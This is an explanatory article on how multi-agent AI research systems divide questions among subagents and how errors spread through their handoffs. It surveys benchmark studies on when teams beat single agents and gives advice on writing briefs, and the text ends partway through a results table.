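# Multi-agent AI research systems and how errors spread through them

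## How a team of AI agents carries out a research task

A multi-agent research system is software in which several AI agents work together on one research question. One agent splits the question into parts, other agents research the parts at the same time, and the first agent writes an answer from their findings. Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes in detail one such system, the Research feature of the company's Claude assistant. Coding tools from several companies now work in a similar way.

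Dividing the work lets a system go through far more material than a single agent could consider at once, but it takes much more computing. It also means that the agent writing the answer relies on other agents' summaries and has not read most of the evidence itself. The extra agents sometimes catch mistakes and sometimes pass them along or make them harder to see.

### Agents, and what they pass to each other

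An agent here means a large language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model itself only turns text into more text. Tools are programs it can call, such as a web search. In the loop, the model writes down a next step, the software around it carries out that step, the result comes back as new text, and the model continues from there. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop roughly like this:

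$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

The history $h_t$ contains everything the agent can see at step $t$, starting with its instructions. The language model supplies the decision rule $\pi$, which picks an action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$, such as the web, returns an observation $o_t$, and the software appends the action and the observation to the history. The agent can therefore use only its history and what the model learned in training. If one agent finds a fact, another agent can use it only if it is added to that agent's history.

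An agent's history cannot grow forever, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The quality of the model's output can decline well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, nearly all of it useless for the diagnosis. If a second agent does the lookup in its own window and sends back only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, the first agent can stay focused on the fault.

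In all these systems, a lead agent (also called an "orchestrator" or "main agent") plans the work, assigns subtasks and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that the lead agent starts for one subtask, with its own context window. The lead agent sends it written instructions, called a brief, and gets back condensed findings, called a report. A handoff is the passing of a brief, a report or any other intermediate result from one agent to another. A checking agent (also called a "critic", "verifier" or "reviewer") looks for faults in other agents' conclusions.

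The trace is the full record of a run: what the agents wrote, which tools they called, and what the tools returned. A subagent's report on its work is a very small extract from the trace, and the subagent chooses what to include. Kim and colleagues call this kind of communication lossy, as when compressing a photograph discards detail. The lead agent cannot recover the missing detail from the report alone.

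### One query through Anthropic's Research system

Suppose a user asks for a list of companies building AI agents in 2025, the example in Anthropic's diagram. The system starts a lead agent, which Anthropic calls the LeadResearcher. This agent first reasons in writing about which tools suit the question, how complex the question is, how many subagents to start and what each should do. It then saves its plan to a store outside the context window, called Memory, because the system truncates the lead agent's context past 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.

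The lead agent then writes a brief for each subagent. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, because subagents given short, vague instructions misread their tasks or repeated each other's searches. The lead agent typically starts three to five subagents at once.

Each subagent then searches, often running three or more tool calls in parallel. When results arrive, it writes a short assessment of their quality and what is still missing, then uses that to write the next query. The agents tended to start with long, specific queries that returned few results, so the engineers prompted them to start broad and narrow down. When a subagent finishes, it sends its report, in this case a list of companies, to the lead agent.

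In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited while the subagents searched. It could not redirect them mid-search, and they could not coordinate with each other. If two subagents listed the same company under different names, only the lead agent could notice the duplicate, because only it had both reports.

Once the subagents have reported, the lead agent combines their reports and decides whether it has enough information. If not, it starts more subagents or changes its strategy, and the cycle repeats. It bases this decision largely on the reports, which is a weakness because they may not show what a subagent missed. If a subagent misses half the market but returns a tidy, confidently worded list, the lead agent has little reason to look again.

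Once the lead agent stops, the system passes all the findings to a CitationAgent, which reads the collected documents and the draft answer and works out where the citations belong. The user then receives the answer with its citations.

That last pass attaches sources to claims, which helps readers verify them, but it does not challenge the conclusions. A fully cited list can still include a company because a web page was wrong about it, or omit companies that no subagent looked for. In the workflow Anthropic described, no separate agent was assigned to argue against the answer.

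Anthropic has since built a tool that does include such a job. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, part of the current documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, describes a built-in command called `/deep-research`. Agents search from several angles, cross-check the sources they find and vote on each claim, and the final answer leaves out claims that fail. If the verifying agents could not check a claim, for instance because of a rate limit, the answer lists it as unverified. Treating such claims as refuted would throw away true findings whenever a server was busy.

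### Four ways to connect the agents

The Research system is one way to connect agents. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT defined four ways, so that they could vary the connections while keeping tools, prompts and computing budget constant.

| Arrangement | Who sees whose work | How the answer comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sees only its own work; a combining step receives every output | The combining step joins the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote |
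| Centralized | The lead agent sees every report; subagents see neither each other's work nor each other's messages | The lead agent combines the reports, over one or more rounds |
| Decentralized | Every agent exchanges messages with every other agent | The agents debate in rounds and settle on a consensus |
| Hybrid | The lead agent sees every report, and subagents also exchange a limited number of messages | The lead agent combines the reports, with some exchange between subagents along the way |

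In the independent arrangement, Kim and colleagues joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so that any gain would come from parallel work alone. Products that keep their agents apart usually do more than join the outputs. In Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, a mode named Council has one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model each write a complete answer to the same question, as the Microsoft employee gauravanand explained in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026). A third model then acts as judge and summarizes where the two answers agree and where they differ.

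Centralized systems depend heavily on one lead agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that subagents generally cannot see the full task, so they are poorly placed to object if the lead agent divides it badly. Subagents also have to share their findings through the lead agent. In an example from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a subagent reviewing code for security problems finds a flaw in how users log in, which is relevant to another subagent's analysis of the software's architecture. The second subagent learns of the flaw only if the lead agent recognizes the connection and passes it on. Details are often lost after several such handoffs.

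Letting agents communicate directly removes that bottleneck. In one version, which Anthropic calls shared state, all agents read from and write to a common store. An agent reading academic papers might record the name of an important researcher, and an agent covering industry can then immediately look up that researcher's company. But mistakes also spread through the store. Once an agent has read another agent's wrong answer, its own answer is no longer independent evidence, and Reid and colleagues warn of groupthink in groups of this kind.

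Most current coding tools are centralized. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as tools in which a main agent delegates to subagents that work in isolated contexts and return short summaries. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex waits for all requested results before giving one consolidated response, and by default its subagents cannot start their own subagents. Newer OpenAI documentation describes a setting called Ultra, at which ChatGPT can delegate suitable work without the user asking. Claude Code also offers agent teams and messaging between sessions for sessions that need to communicate.

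In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, such as `/deep-research`, Claude first writes a script. The script, rather than Claude, then determines which agents run next and stores their intermediate results. Only the final answer goes into the main agent's context window, so a run can involve hundreds of agents without filling it.

### Where a checking agent can sit

A checking agent can examine each report before the lead agent uses it. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes this arrangement, in which some agents work on a problem from separate angles, others try to refute their findings, and the system checks results before including them in the answer. A checker that sees only one report can concentrate on a few claims and their sources, but it cannot detect that the report contradicts another one or that the lead agent failed to assign part of the question.

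A reviewer can also examine the combined answer. In Critique, the default mode of Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, a GPT model writes the draft and a Claude model reviews it. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the answer covers the request and whether citations support the key claims. It can detect contradictions and some omissions, but it cannot easily detect that an earlier step dropped a caveat unless it also gets the subagents' reports or traces.

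A system can check both the individual pieces of work and the assembled result. Anthropic gives the example of rewriting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language. Hundreds of agents translated files, two reviewers checked each file, and agents then made repairs in a loop until the assembled program built and passed its tests. The second check relied on a test suite, which a written research answer rarely has.

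Checkers also differ in how they handle faults. In the pattern Anthropic calls generator-verifier, the checker accepts the work or sends it back with objections, and the original agent revises it until the checker accepts it or the attempts run out. The reviewer in Critique instead writes an improved version itself. This is quicker, but it makes the reviewer the last agent to edit the text, so its edits need checking too.

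### Where errors enter

Errors can enter a run at five points, which the company list can illustrate:

1. In the brief, the lead agent can describe a subtask badly or leave part of the question unassigned. If the brief asks for "startups", the large firms are gone before anyone has searched.
2. During the search, a subagent can choose the wrong tool, trust a poor source or misread a good one. People testing Anthropic's early agents noticed that they consistently preferred content farms, pages written to rank high in search results, to academic PDFs and personal blogs.
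3. In the report, the subagent can misstate what it found or leave out the part that mattered.
4. During merging, the lead agent can drop a finding, fuse two that do not belong together, or overlook a contradiction between reports.
5. In the check, a checking agent can pass a false claim, reject a true one or, if it edits, add a mistake of its own.

The final answer rarely shows which of these happened. When users complained that Anthropic's agents were missing "obvious information", the engineers had to add full tracing before they could tell whether the queries, the sources or the tools caused the problem.

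Errors at these points also take different forms, and a check that works against one form can be useless against another. The most familiar form is a wrong claim. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units", after which a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000. Anyone who goes back to the chart can catch that mistake. Missing information is harder to catch because there is no sentence to compare with a source, so a checker has to ask what the answer should contain.

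Duplicated work, where two agents do the same thing without being instructed to, wastes effort and can also mislead. (Council's two answers to one question are deliberate, so they do not count.) If two subagents happen to read the same web page, they will report the same figure, and a lead agent without information about the shared page may count this as two independent confirmations.

In the last form, a doubt about a finding gets lost as the finding is passed on. For example, a subagent might find a company's headcount on an undated page and note that the number may be old. Its report gives the number but omits the caveat, the lead agent copies the number into the answer, and the CitationAgent links it to the page. The citation is accurate and the number may be right, but without the caveat, the reader has more confidence in the number than the subagent did.

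## Deciding whether to divide the work

Each handoff can lose a caveat or a finding, so splitting up a question needs to bring a benefit that justifies the risk. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A single agent searched slowly, one query after another, and failed to find the answer, while a lead agent that divided the job among subagents succeeded.

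On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic's post gives only this relative figure, not the underlying scores. The team also cost much more to run because it used more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times. If the two averages cover similar questions, a team uses nearly four times the tokens of one agent.

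### How much of the gain is extra computation

Anthropic's engineers studied what separated good results from bad ones on BrowseComp, a test in which agents have to find obscure facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concluded that teams of agents work mainly because they let a system use enough tokens on the problem.

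Dividing the work can still produce a real gain. An agent whose context window is nearly full may have no good way to use another million tokens, while subagents with fresh windows can use them well. But a fair test must give the single agent as much computation as the multi-agent system, and many published tests do not.

The simplest way to spend more on a single model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies with this alternative in mind. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single model that had one attempt. In 53 of those, the team's advantage disappeared once the single model could make several attempts. Against opponents with repeated attempts or a matched budget, the teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower.

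One of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Single attempts averaged 67.0% accuracy. A simple vote over five agents' initial answers scored 74.7%, but after the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%. Comparing only the debate result with single attempts makes debate appear to add 4.5 points, although the gain came from the extra attempts and debate reduced it by about three points.

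*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatically designed multi-agent systems with a vote among five answers from a single model. The vote usually did better, including on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research test related to BrowseComp, and the multi-agent systems cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the vote.

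The same researchers then built a task to suit a team. The system receives a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and must work out which investor could reach a profit target first. The automatically designed teams still lost to the vote. A team that the researchers designed by hand beat the vote, except when the team ran on the older GPT-4o. It ran a separate chain of lookups and calculations for each investor and used ordinary code for the final comparison. The task could be divided, but the automatic designs had not divided it well.

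Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held constant the number of tokens that a system could spend on intermediate reasoning. They tested five team designs on questions that link several facts together. The single agent came first, or statistically level with first, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning. Their explanation rests on a standard result in information theory:

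$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ is everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ is the set of messages a team derives from $C$. $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, so a team that works only from summaries starts at a disadvantage.

The argument has two gaps that matter for research. First, as Tran and Kiela point out, a real model may use a long or cluttered context badly, in which case a good summary can be more useful than the full text. Second, the argument assumes that $M$ comes from $C$, but subagents that search the web return material from pages the single agent never opened. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can add information about the answer only if the agents hold evidence beyond what they all share. A divided web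 search can meet this condition, unlike a debate among agents with identical prompts.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee success. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with one open-weight model, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a question with four possible answers and did worse than random guessing.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

The broadest comparison so far is the scaling study by Kim and colleagues. They tested a single agent and the four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. Every system had the same limit on total turns, so each team member had fewer turns than a single agent.

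| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with a centralized team | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
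| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that success on the finance questions rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Those questions are easy to divide, since one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the regulatory filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In PlanCraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto the grid and crafts. A team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third moved the stone and crafted the wall, which was the only necessary work.

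The result for web research is less encouraging than Anthropic's. The centralized arrangement, which most research products use, gained almost nothing on BrowseComp-Plus. Agents that could all talk to each other had a relative gain of 9.2%, or less than three percentage points. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when a single agent already does well, and that they start to hurt once its success rate passes about 45%. The direction is plausible, since a strong agent leaves fewer failures to fix. The exact threshold is much less certain, because it comes from dividing one estimated effect by another, and the confidence interval of the first includes zero. The full statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains a little over a third of the variation in configurations left out of the fitting.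 A much simpler version, which uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360.

The model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and each ran on only 20 to 100 tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would choose for a new kind of question.

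Some newer models are exceptions to the 45% rule. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, tested four models on BrowseComp with and without subagents, under the same budget. With subagents, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 67.4% to 75.3%, Qwen3.8-Max from 63.2% to 72.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 65.2% to 71.2%. The smallest model, Ling-3-Flash, fell from 59.0% to 58.0%. After Wu and colleagues trained Ling to delegate and to write better reports, subagents raised its score from 66.5% to 73.5%.

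This is probably the best current evidence that delegation helps with web research, but the comparison lists token use only for the runs with subagents. The two modes had equal limits, but they may not have used the same number of tokens. The setup also differs from Kim and colleagues' in ways that could explain the better results. The main agent can search for itself and delegate only when that seems useful, and a verifier checks each report before the main agent gets it.

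Stronger models gained most here, which sits awkwardly with another 2026 result. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, compared teams with single agents in 18 experiments, and found that gains shrank or reversed as models got stronger. To separate the effect of a plan from the effect of a handoff, they included a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks as the team but kept everything in one context. They describe the gain from each handoff as

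$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m)$$

where $M$ is one agent's full history and $m$ is the summary passed to the next agent. The first term is the amount of text-borne information that the summary leaves out, which counts as a benefit because clutter distracts the next agent. $\Delta(m)$ is the part of the lost information that the next agent needed. The weight $\beta$ is larger for stronger models, which cope better with clutter and so have more to lose from a missing detail. Yu and colleagues do not measure $\beta$ directly, so the formula is more useful for thinking about a handoff than for predicting a score.

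The two results may be compatible. A weak model benefits from a short, clean context but may be bad at deciding what to delegate. The agent teams in Yu and colleagues' study followed a planned sequence of subtasks, while Wu and colleagues let each model decide when to call subagents and what to ask them. If this explanation is right, untrained Ling lacked the skill to use its subagents, and the larger models had it.

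### When parallel work saves time

People often choose a team for speed. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running subagents and their tool calls in parallel. How much time a team can save depends heavily on its slowest member, and Wu and colleagues give three formulas that make this visible:

$$C_{\text{seq}} = N_M + \sum_g \sum_i N_{g,i} \qquad C_{\text{crit}} = N_M + \sum_g \max_i N_{g,i} \qquad S = \frac{C_{\text{seq}}}{C_{\text{crit}}}$$

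$N_M$ is the number of tool calls by the lead agent, counting the start of each batch of subagents as one call. $N_{g,i}$ is the number of calls by subagent $i$ in batch $g$, excluding the one that returns its report. The sequential total $C_{\text{seq}}$ adds up all the agents' calls, as if they had taken turns. The critical-path total $C_{\text{crit}}$ includes only one subagent from each batch, the one with the most calls, because the lead agent has to wait for it. The speedup $S$ is $C_{\text{seq}} / C_{\text{crit}}$.

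Suppose a lead agent makes 10 calls of its own and starts one batch:

| Calls by each subagent | Sequential cost | Critical-path cost | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 58 | 22 | 2.6 |
| 12, 12, 12, 60 | 106 | 70 | 1.5 |
| Eight subagents with 12 each, four of them repeating the others' work | 106 | 22 | 4.8 |

One slow subagent more than triples the wait. Adding subagents for the other parts would not help, but splitting the slow subtask into two halves of 30 calls each would shorten the critical path to 40. The speedup figure can mislead, because it is highest in the last row, where half the subagents duplicate work and the duplicated calls lengthen the hypothetical sequential run.

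A speedup of 2.6 therefore does not mean that the team finishes 2.6 times sooner than a single agent would, because a single agent repeats fewer searches and might have needed only 40 calls. In Wu and colleagues' BrowseComp runs, the speedups ranged from 1.35 to 1.71. The formulas also treat every call as equally long, although a real search may take a second or a minute.

### Three coding tools with and without subagents

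The largest direct test of delegation in commercial tools comes from programming. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 5) and Kimi Code (K3). Each tool ran 354 tasks, once with subagents available and once without, with the same prompts, time limits and models. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,780. The table gives the percentage of tasks fully solved without and with subagents.

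| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fix one issue) | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero (rewrite code in another language) | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo (build a project from a description) | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| ProgramBench (rebuild a program from its behavior) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
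| LoopsBench (a long series of dependent changes) | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

Subagents did the most harm on the short tasks and helped a little on the longest ones. With subagents, the average share of tests passed fell by 8.3 points on RepoZero and rose by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, and the effects on benchmarks with tasks of intermediate length were between these. The gains come from small samples, though. LoopsBench had 28 tasks, so Claude Code's improvement amounts to four of them. Across all tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code solved significantly fewer with subagents, and Codex's slight improvement could be chance. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the differences are surely luck. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine tasks only with subagents and nine others only without them.

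Using subagents raised token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the single-agent level, depending on the tool. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with subagents and 7.7 million without. Average run times increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. When both modes solved the same task, subagents cut the run time by at least a fifth in only 12.6% of cases.

To find out why, annotators read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and compared each with its single-agent counterpart. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 runs.

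The largest group, 267 failures, involved shared files. Agents overwrote each other's work or changed a folder that another agent was using. In one Codex run, a subagent replaced files that the main agent had already written and built, and the main agent had to reconcile the two agents' work.

Another 233 failures came from poor management after the subagents had started. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. It spent 17.5 minutes preparing, then assigned the tool's commands to 20 subagents and waited for the whole batch, assuming they had two hours. Two reported back before the deadline stopped the other 18. The main agent never assembled or tested the combined program, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests.

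Poor division of the work caused 229 failures, and in 154 of those the tool started so many subagents that it used up its time or budget. Some runs divided the wrong part of the job. Kimi Code once assigned 17 subagents to investigate how a program behaved but none to write the replacement, which passed none of its 785 tests. The other 75 failures came from problems with context, such as briefs that left out requirements or replacement subagents that started over because they had no record of earlier progress.

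Li and colleagues also studied 131 pairs of runs in which the version with subagents did better. In some, subagents handled separate parts while the main agent did the central work, which in one case cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds. In others, two agents tried the same problem and the main agent chose or combined the better parts of their work. In still others, a subagent found a mistake while it could still be corrected. Because the researchers picked only pairs in which subagents did better, these cases show how delegation can help but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

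### What carries over to research

File conflicts should matter less in research, because research subagents mostly read. The distinction between reading and writing is central to the best-known argument against multi-agent systems, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Yan argued that every action contains unstated decisions, and that agents will make conflicting decisions if they cannot see each other's. If one subagent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird, the two may have different visual styles even if both subagents saw the original request. Yan recommended using a single agent with one continuous context, and compressing its history if the task runs long.

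Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still objected to agents writing in parallel but accepted using several agents when only one writes and the others search, review or advise. Cognition had by then gone further in its own product. In March 2026 it described a Devin that splits a job among other Devins, each with a clean context and its own machine. The coordinating Devin can read the others' full traces and correct them midway. Yan reports that this took a lot of work. Managing agents gave overly rigid instructions and assumed that their subagents knew things they had never been told. Yan still regards loosely organized swarms as mostly a distraction. These posts report a company's experience with its own product and include no controlled comparison with a single agent, but the file conflicts that Li and colleagues counted closely match what Yan had predicted.

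A version of the Flappy Bird problem also occurs in research. Two subagents compiling a list of AI companies may define "AI company" differently, or take revenue from different years, and the lead agent then merges figures that are not comparable. The failures of timing and division are also nearly the same in research. A lead agent can wait too long for one search, start too many searches, or leave part of the question unassigned.

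Lost information is probably a bigger problem in research than the coding results suggest. The annotators recorded only one failure in which a handoff left out something important, but in coding the main agent can open a subagent's files and run tests. A research subagent may leave only its report, and a caveat missing from that report does not trigger an error.

### A decision rule

Start with one agent, and divide the question only if all of the following are true:

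1. Agents can research the parts without waiting for each other's results. A list of companies usually allows this. A search in which each clue leads to the next does not.
2. The parts need different sources, and together they involve more reading than one context window can handle well.
3. The lead agent can state in advance what each part should cover and how to define the terms, so that the reports will fit together.
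4. The answer is worth roughly four times the tokens of a single agent.

The rules in Anthropic's prompts are a reasonable starting point for choosing the size of the team: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research with clearly separate parts. The subagents should have a deadline that leaves the lead agent time to fill gaps, and one agent should write the answer.

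If the same kind of question will come up often, it is worth comparing a team with a single agent on about 20 real examples. The single agent should be allowed to use as many tokens as the team, including on repeated attempts. If it does as well as the team, it is the better choice.

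## Dividing the question and writing the briefs

A lead agent has to tell each subagent what to do. In an early version of Anthropic's Research system, the lead agent could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The brief didn't specify which years and industries to cover, or whether the user cared about causes or effects. Each subagent had to decide these points without seeing the others' decisions. When two subagents made the same choice, they duplicated work, and nobody researched the options that none of them chose.

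Duplicated work also uses up effort that could have closed the gaps. If subagent $i$ runs a set of searches $S_i$, the number of different searches the team makes is

$$\Big|\bigcup_i S_i\Big| = \sum_i |S_i| - R$$

where $R$ is the number of repeats. Three subagents with 15 searches each can make 45 different searches. If two of them run the same 15, the team makes only 30.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a question has three parts and three subagents each pick one at random. They cover all three parts in only 6 of the 27 outcomes, or 22% of the time. If every subagent has a 60% chance of picking the first part, 30% of picking the second and 10% of picking the third, the chance of full coverage drops to about 11%.

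### Three briefs for the semiconductor question

A brief needs a limit on effort as well as an objective, boundaries, guidance on sources and an output format, because some of Anthropic's early agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Course slides from UT Austin contrast a request to "be thorough" with one that limits the subagent to five claims and three sources. The sources must be official, and each claim needs a web address and the exact supporting passage.

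Suppose the user wants to know why carmakers ran out of chips in 2021, whether supply was secure in 2025, and what governments did in between. The lead agent could write these three briefs:

| | The 2021 shortage | Supply in 2025 | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Explain why carmakers ran short of chips and estimate how many vehicles they could not build | Find out which kinds of chip were hard to buy and how long buyers waited | List the main subsidies and export controls, and the factories that public money helped to build |
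| Boundaries | 2020 to 2022 only; no government policy | 2025 only; no history and no policy | US, EU, Japan and China, 2021 to 2025; no analysis of causes or of current supply |
| Sources | Annual reports of carmakers and chipmakers, industry statistics; news articles only as leads | Distributors' delivery times, company results from 2025; no undated pages | Laws, budget documents, official announcements; company filings for factory opening dates |
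| Output | At most eight findings, each with date, source, supporting passage and any doubt | One row per kind of chip: waiting time, date, source, any doubt | One row per measure: amount, date, current status, source, any doubt |
| Effort | 10 to 15 tool calls; stop after three searches in a row with nothing new | The same | The same |

The boundaries are the most important part of these briefs. They let each subagent safely ignore what another subagent is covering. To set them, the lead agent also has to decide awkward cases in advance. For example, a factory that received a subsidy in 2022 and opened in 2025 belongs to the third brief. All three briefs should define a shortage the same way, for example as a typical waiting time above 26 weeks.

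Before sending the briefs, the lead agent should compare them with the user's question and look for parts that no subagent has been assigned, a fault that also spoiled some of the coding runs described earlier. Strict boundaries can also cause omissions, because a subagent may come across something important that lies outside every brief. The lead agent can therefore ask each subagent to note such leads in one line, without following them up, and to list what it looked for and did not find. Without that list, the lead agent can't tell whether a search found nothing or was never made.

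### Why copies of one model choose the same work

Writing separate briefs takes effort, but even capable subagents are bad at choosing different topics for themselves when they are copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that set out to build a computer game together, starting at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, which is a separate line of work on the shared code, with the same name. In another experiment, each agent could build anything impressive and could talk to the others. Over half still built either a ray tracer, which is a program that draws realistic images, or a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

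Copies of a model that start with the same instructions make their first decision with the same probabilities. Random sampling lets some copies differ, but if one option has a 60% probability, about 60% of the copies will choose it, however many there are.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing in a more controlled setting. In its system, a coordinating agent called the Advisor gives each worker agent a different experiment. One task was to rewrite an XML-reading library in assembly language. In a test of the Advisor's value, the software withheld its assignments from the workers. The Advisor had proposed three different jobs, but all three workers chose the same one, and none of them improved the program's score. In each of the two repeat runs, all three workers also chose the same job as each other. Later in the first run, two workers submitted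 files identical except for the name of one label.

Using different models helps somewhat. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers to open-ended prompts in 13 languages, using software to score how similar two texts are, up to a maximum of 1. Answers from the same model averaged 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. A team that mixes models should therefore spread out more than a team of copies, but less than a group of people. Copies can also share a wrong belief, which matters more when they agree on a conclusion than when they choose topics.

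Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike than they did in its experiments, because their backgrounds and contexts will differ. A lead agent can create such differences by giving its subagents different briefs, so that their contexts differ from the first step even if they run on the same model.

### Four ways to keep agents apart

**Separate territories.** Assigning the work centrally took at most 0.51% of all tokens and 2.3% of the model cost in two runs that Zhang, Ji and colleagues analyzed, where an Advisor did it. When the software withheld the assignments, progress on the XML task over the next 100 million tokens was 84% lower from one starting point and 53% lower from another. On a second task, making a small program run faster, it was 10% and 46% lower. These are averages of three runs each, and the smallest difference is about as large as the ordinary variation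 between runs. The main weakness of territories is that agents won't look outside them.

Some jobs also have no obvious divisions. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents made good progress while each could pick a different failing test. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so each agent saw failures from a different part of the kernel. If a research question doesn't suggest a division, the lead agent may likewise have to invent one, for instance by period or by type of source.

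**A shared list of work in progress** lets agents choose their own tasks without duplicating work, provided that they cannot ignore it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues also studied CORAL, a system whose agents pick their own experiments and leave notes for each other. Within 13 minutes, two CORAL agents had each built the same two features. When they built the first, neither could see what the other was doing. After they noticed the overlap, one posted a note claiming the next feature. The other had last checked the notes before this one appeared, so it built the feature too.

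Carlini's agents used a stricter list. To claim a task, an agent created a file named after it in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. This works well when tasks have fixed names, as tests do. Research topics don't have fixed names, so two subagents could claim "2025 supply chains" and "current chip market" without conflict and then run the same searches.

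A list of finished work has a different purpose, to stop agents from repeating failures. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had agents write computer-checked proofs in theoretical physics. They gave the agents a shared memory that included failed approaches, because the agents would otherwise have explored each dead end again. But such records can lead several agents to do the same work. In another CORAL run, two agents read the same old note and both rebuilt the feature it described.

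**Staggered starts.** Starting agents one after another can help only if later agents can see what earlier ones have claimed, and it delays the last agent. The evidence that it helps is thin. Anthropic mentions that the 30 game-building agents had all started together, but gives no comparison with a staggered group.

**Later rounds aimed at gaps.** A lead agent can also accept some overlap in the first round and use the results to direct the next. In *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), the lead agent, called the Navigator, collects findings from several search agents and tracks which ones support or contradict each claim. It then starts a new search for each claim with too little support, each unresolved contradiction and each part of the question that no finding addresses.

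| Method, with the same search model | Score on BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| One search agent | 55.0% |
| Eight search agents, majority vote | 56.2% |
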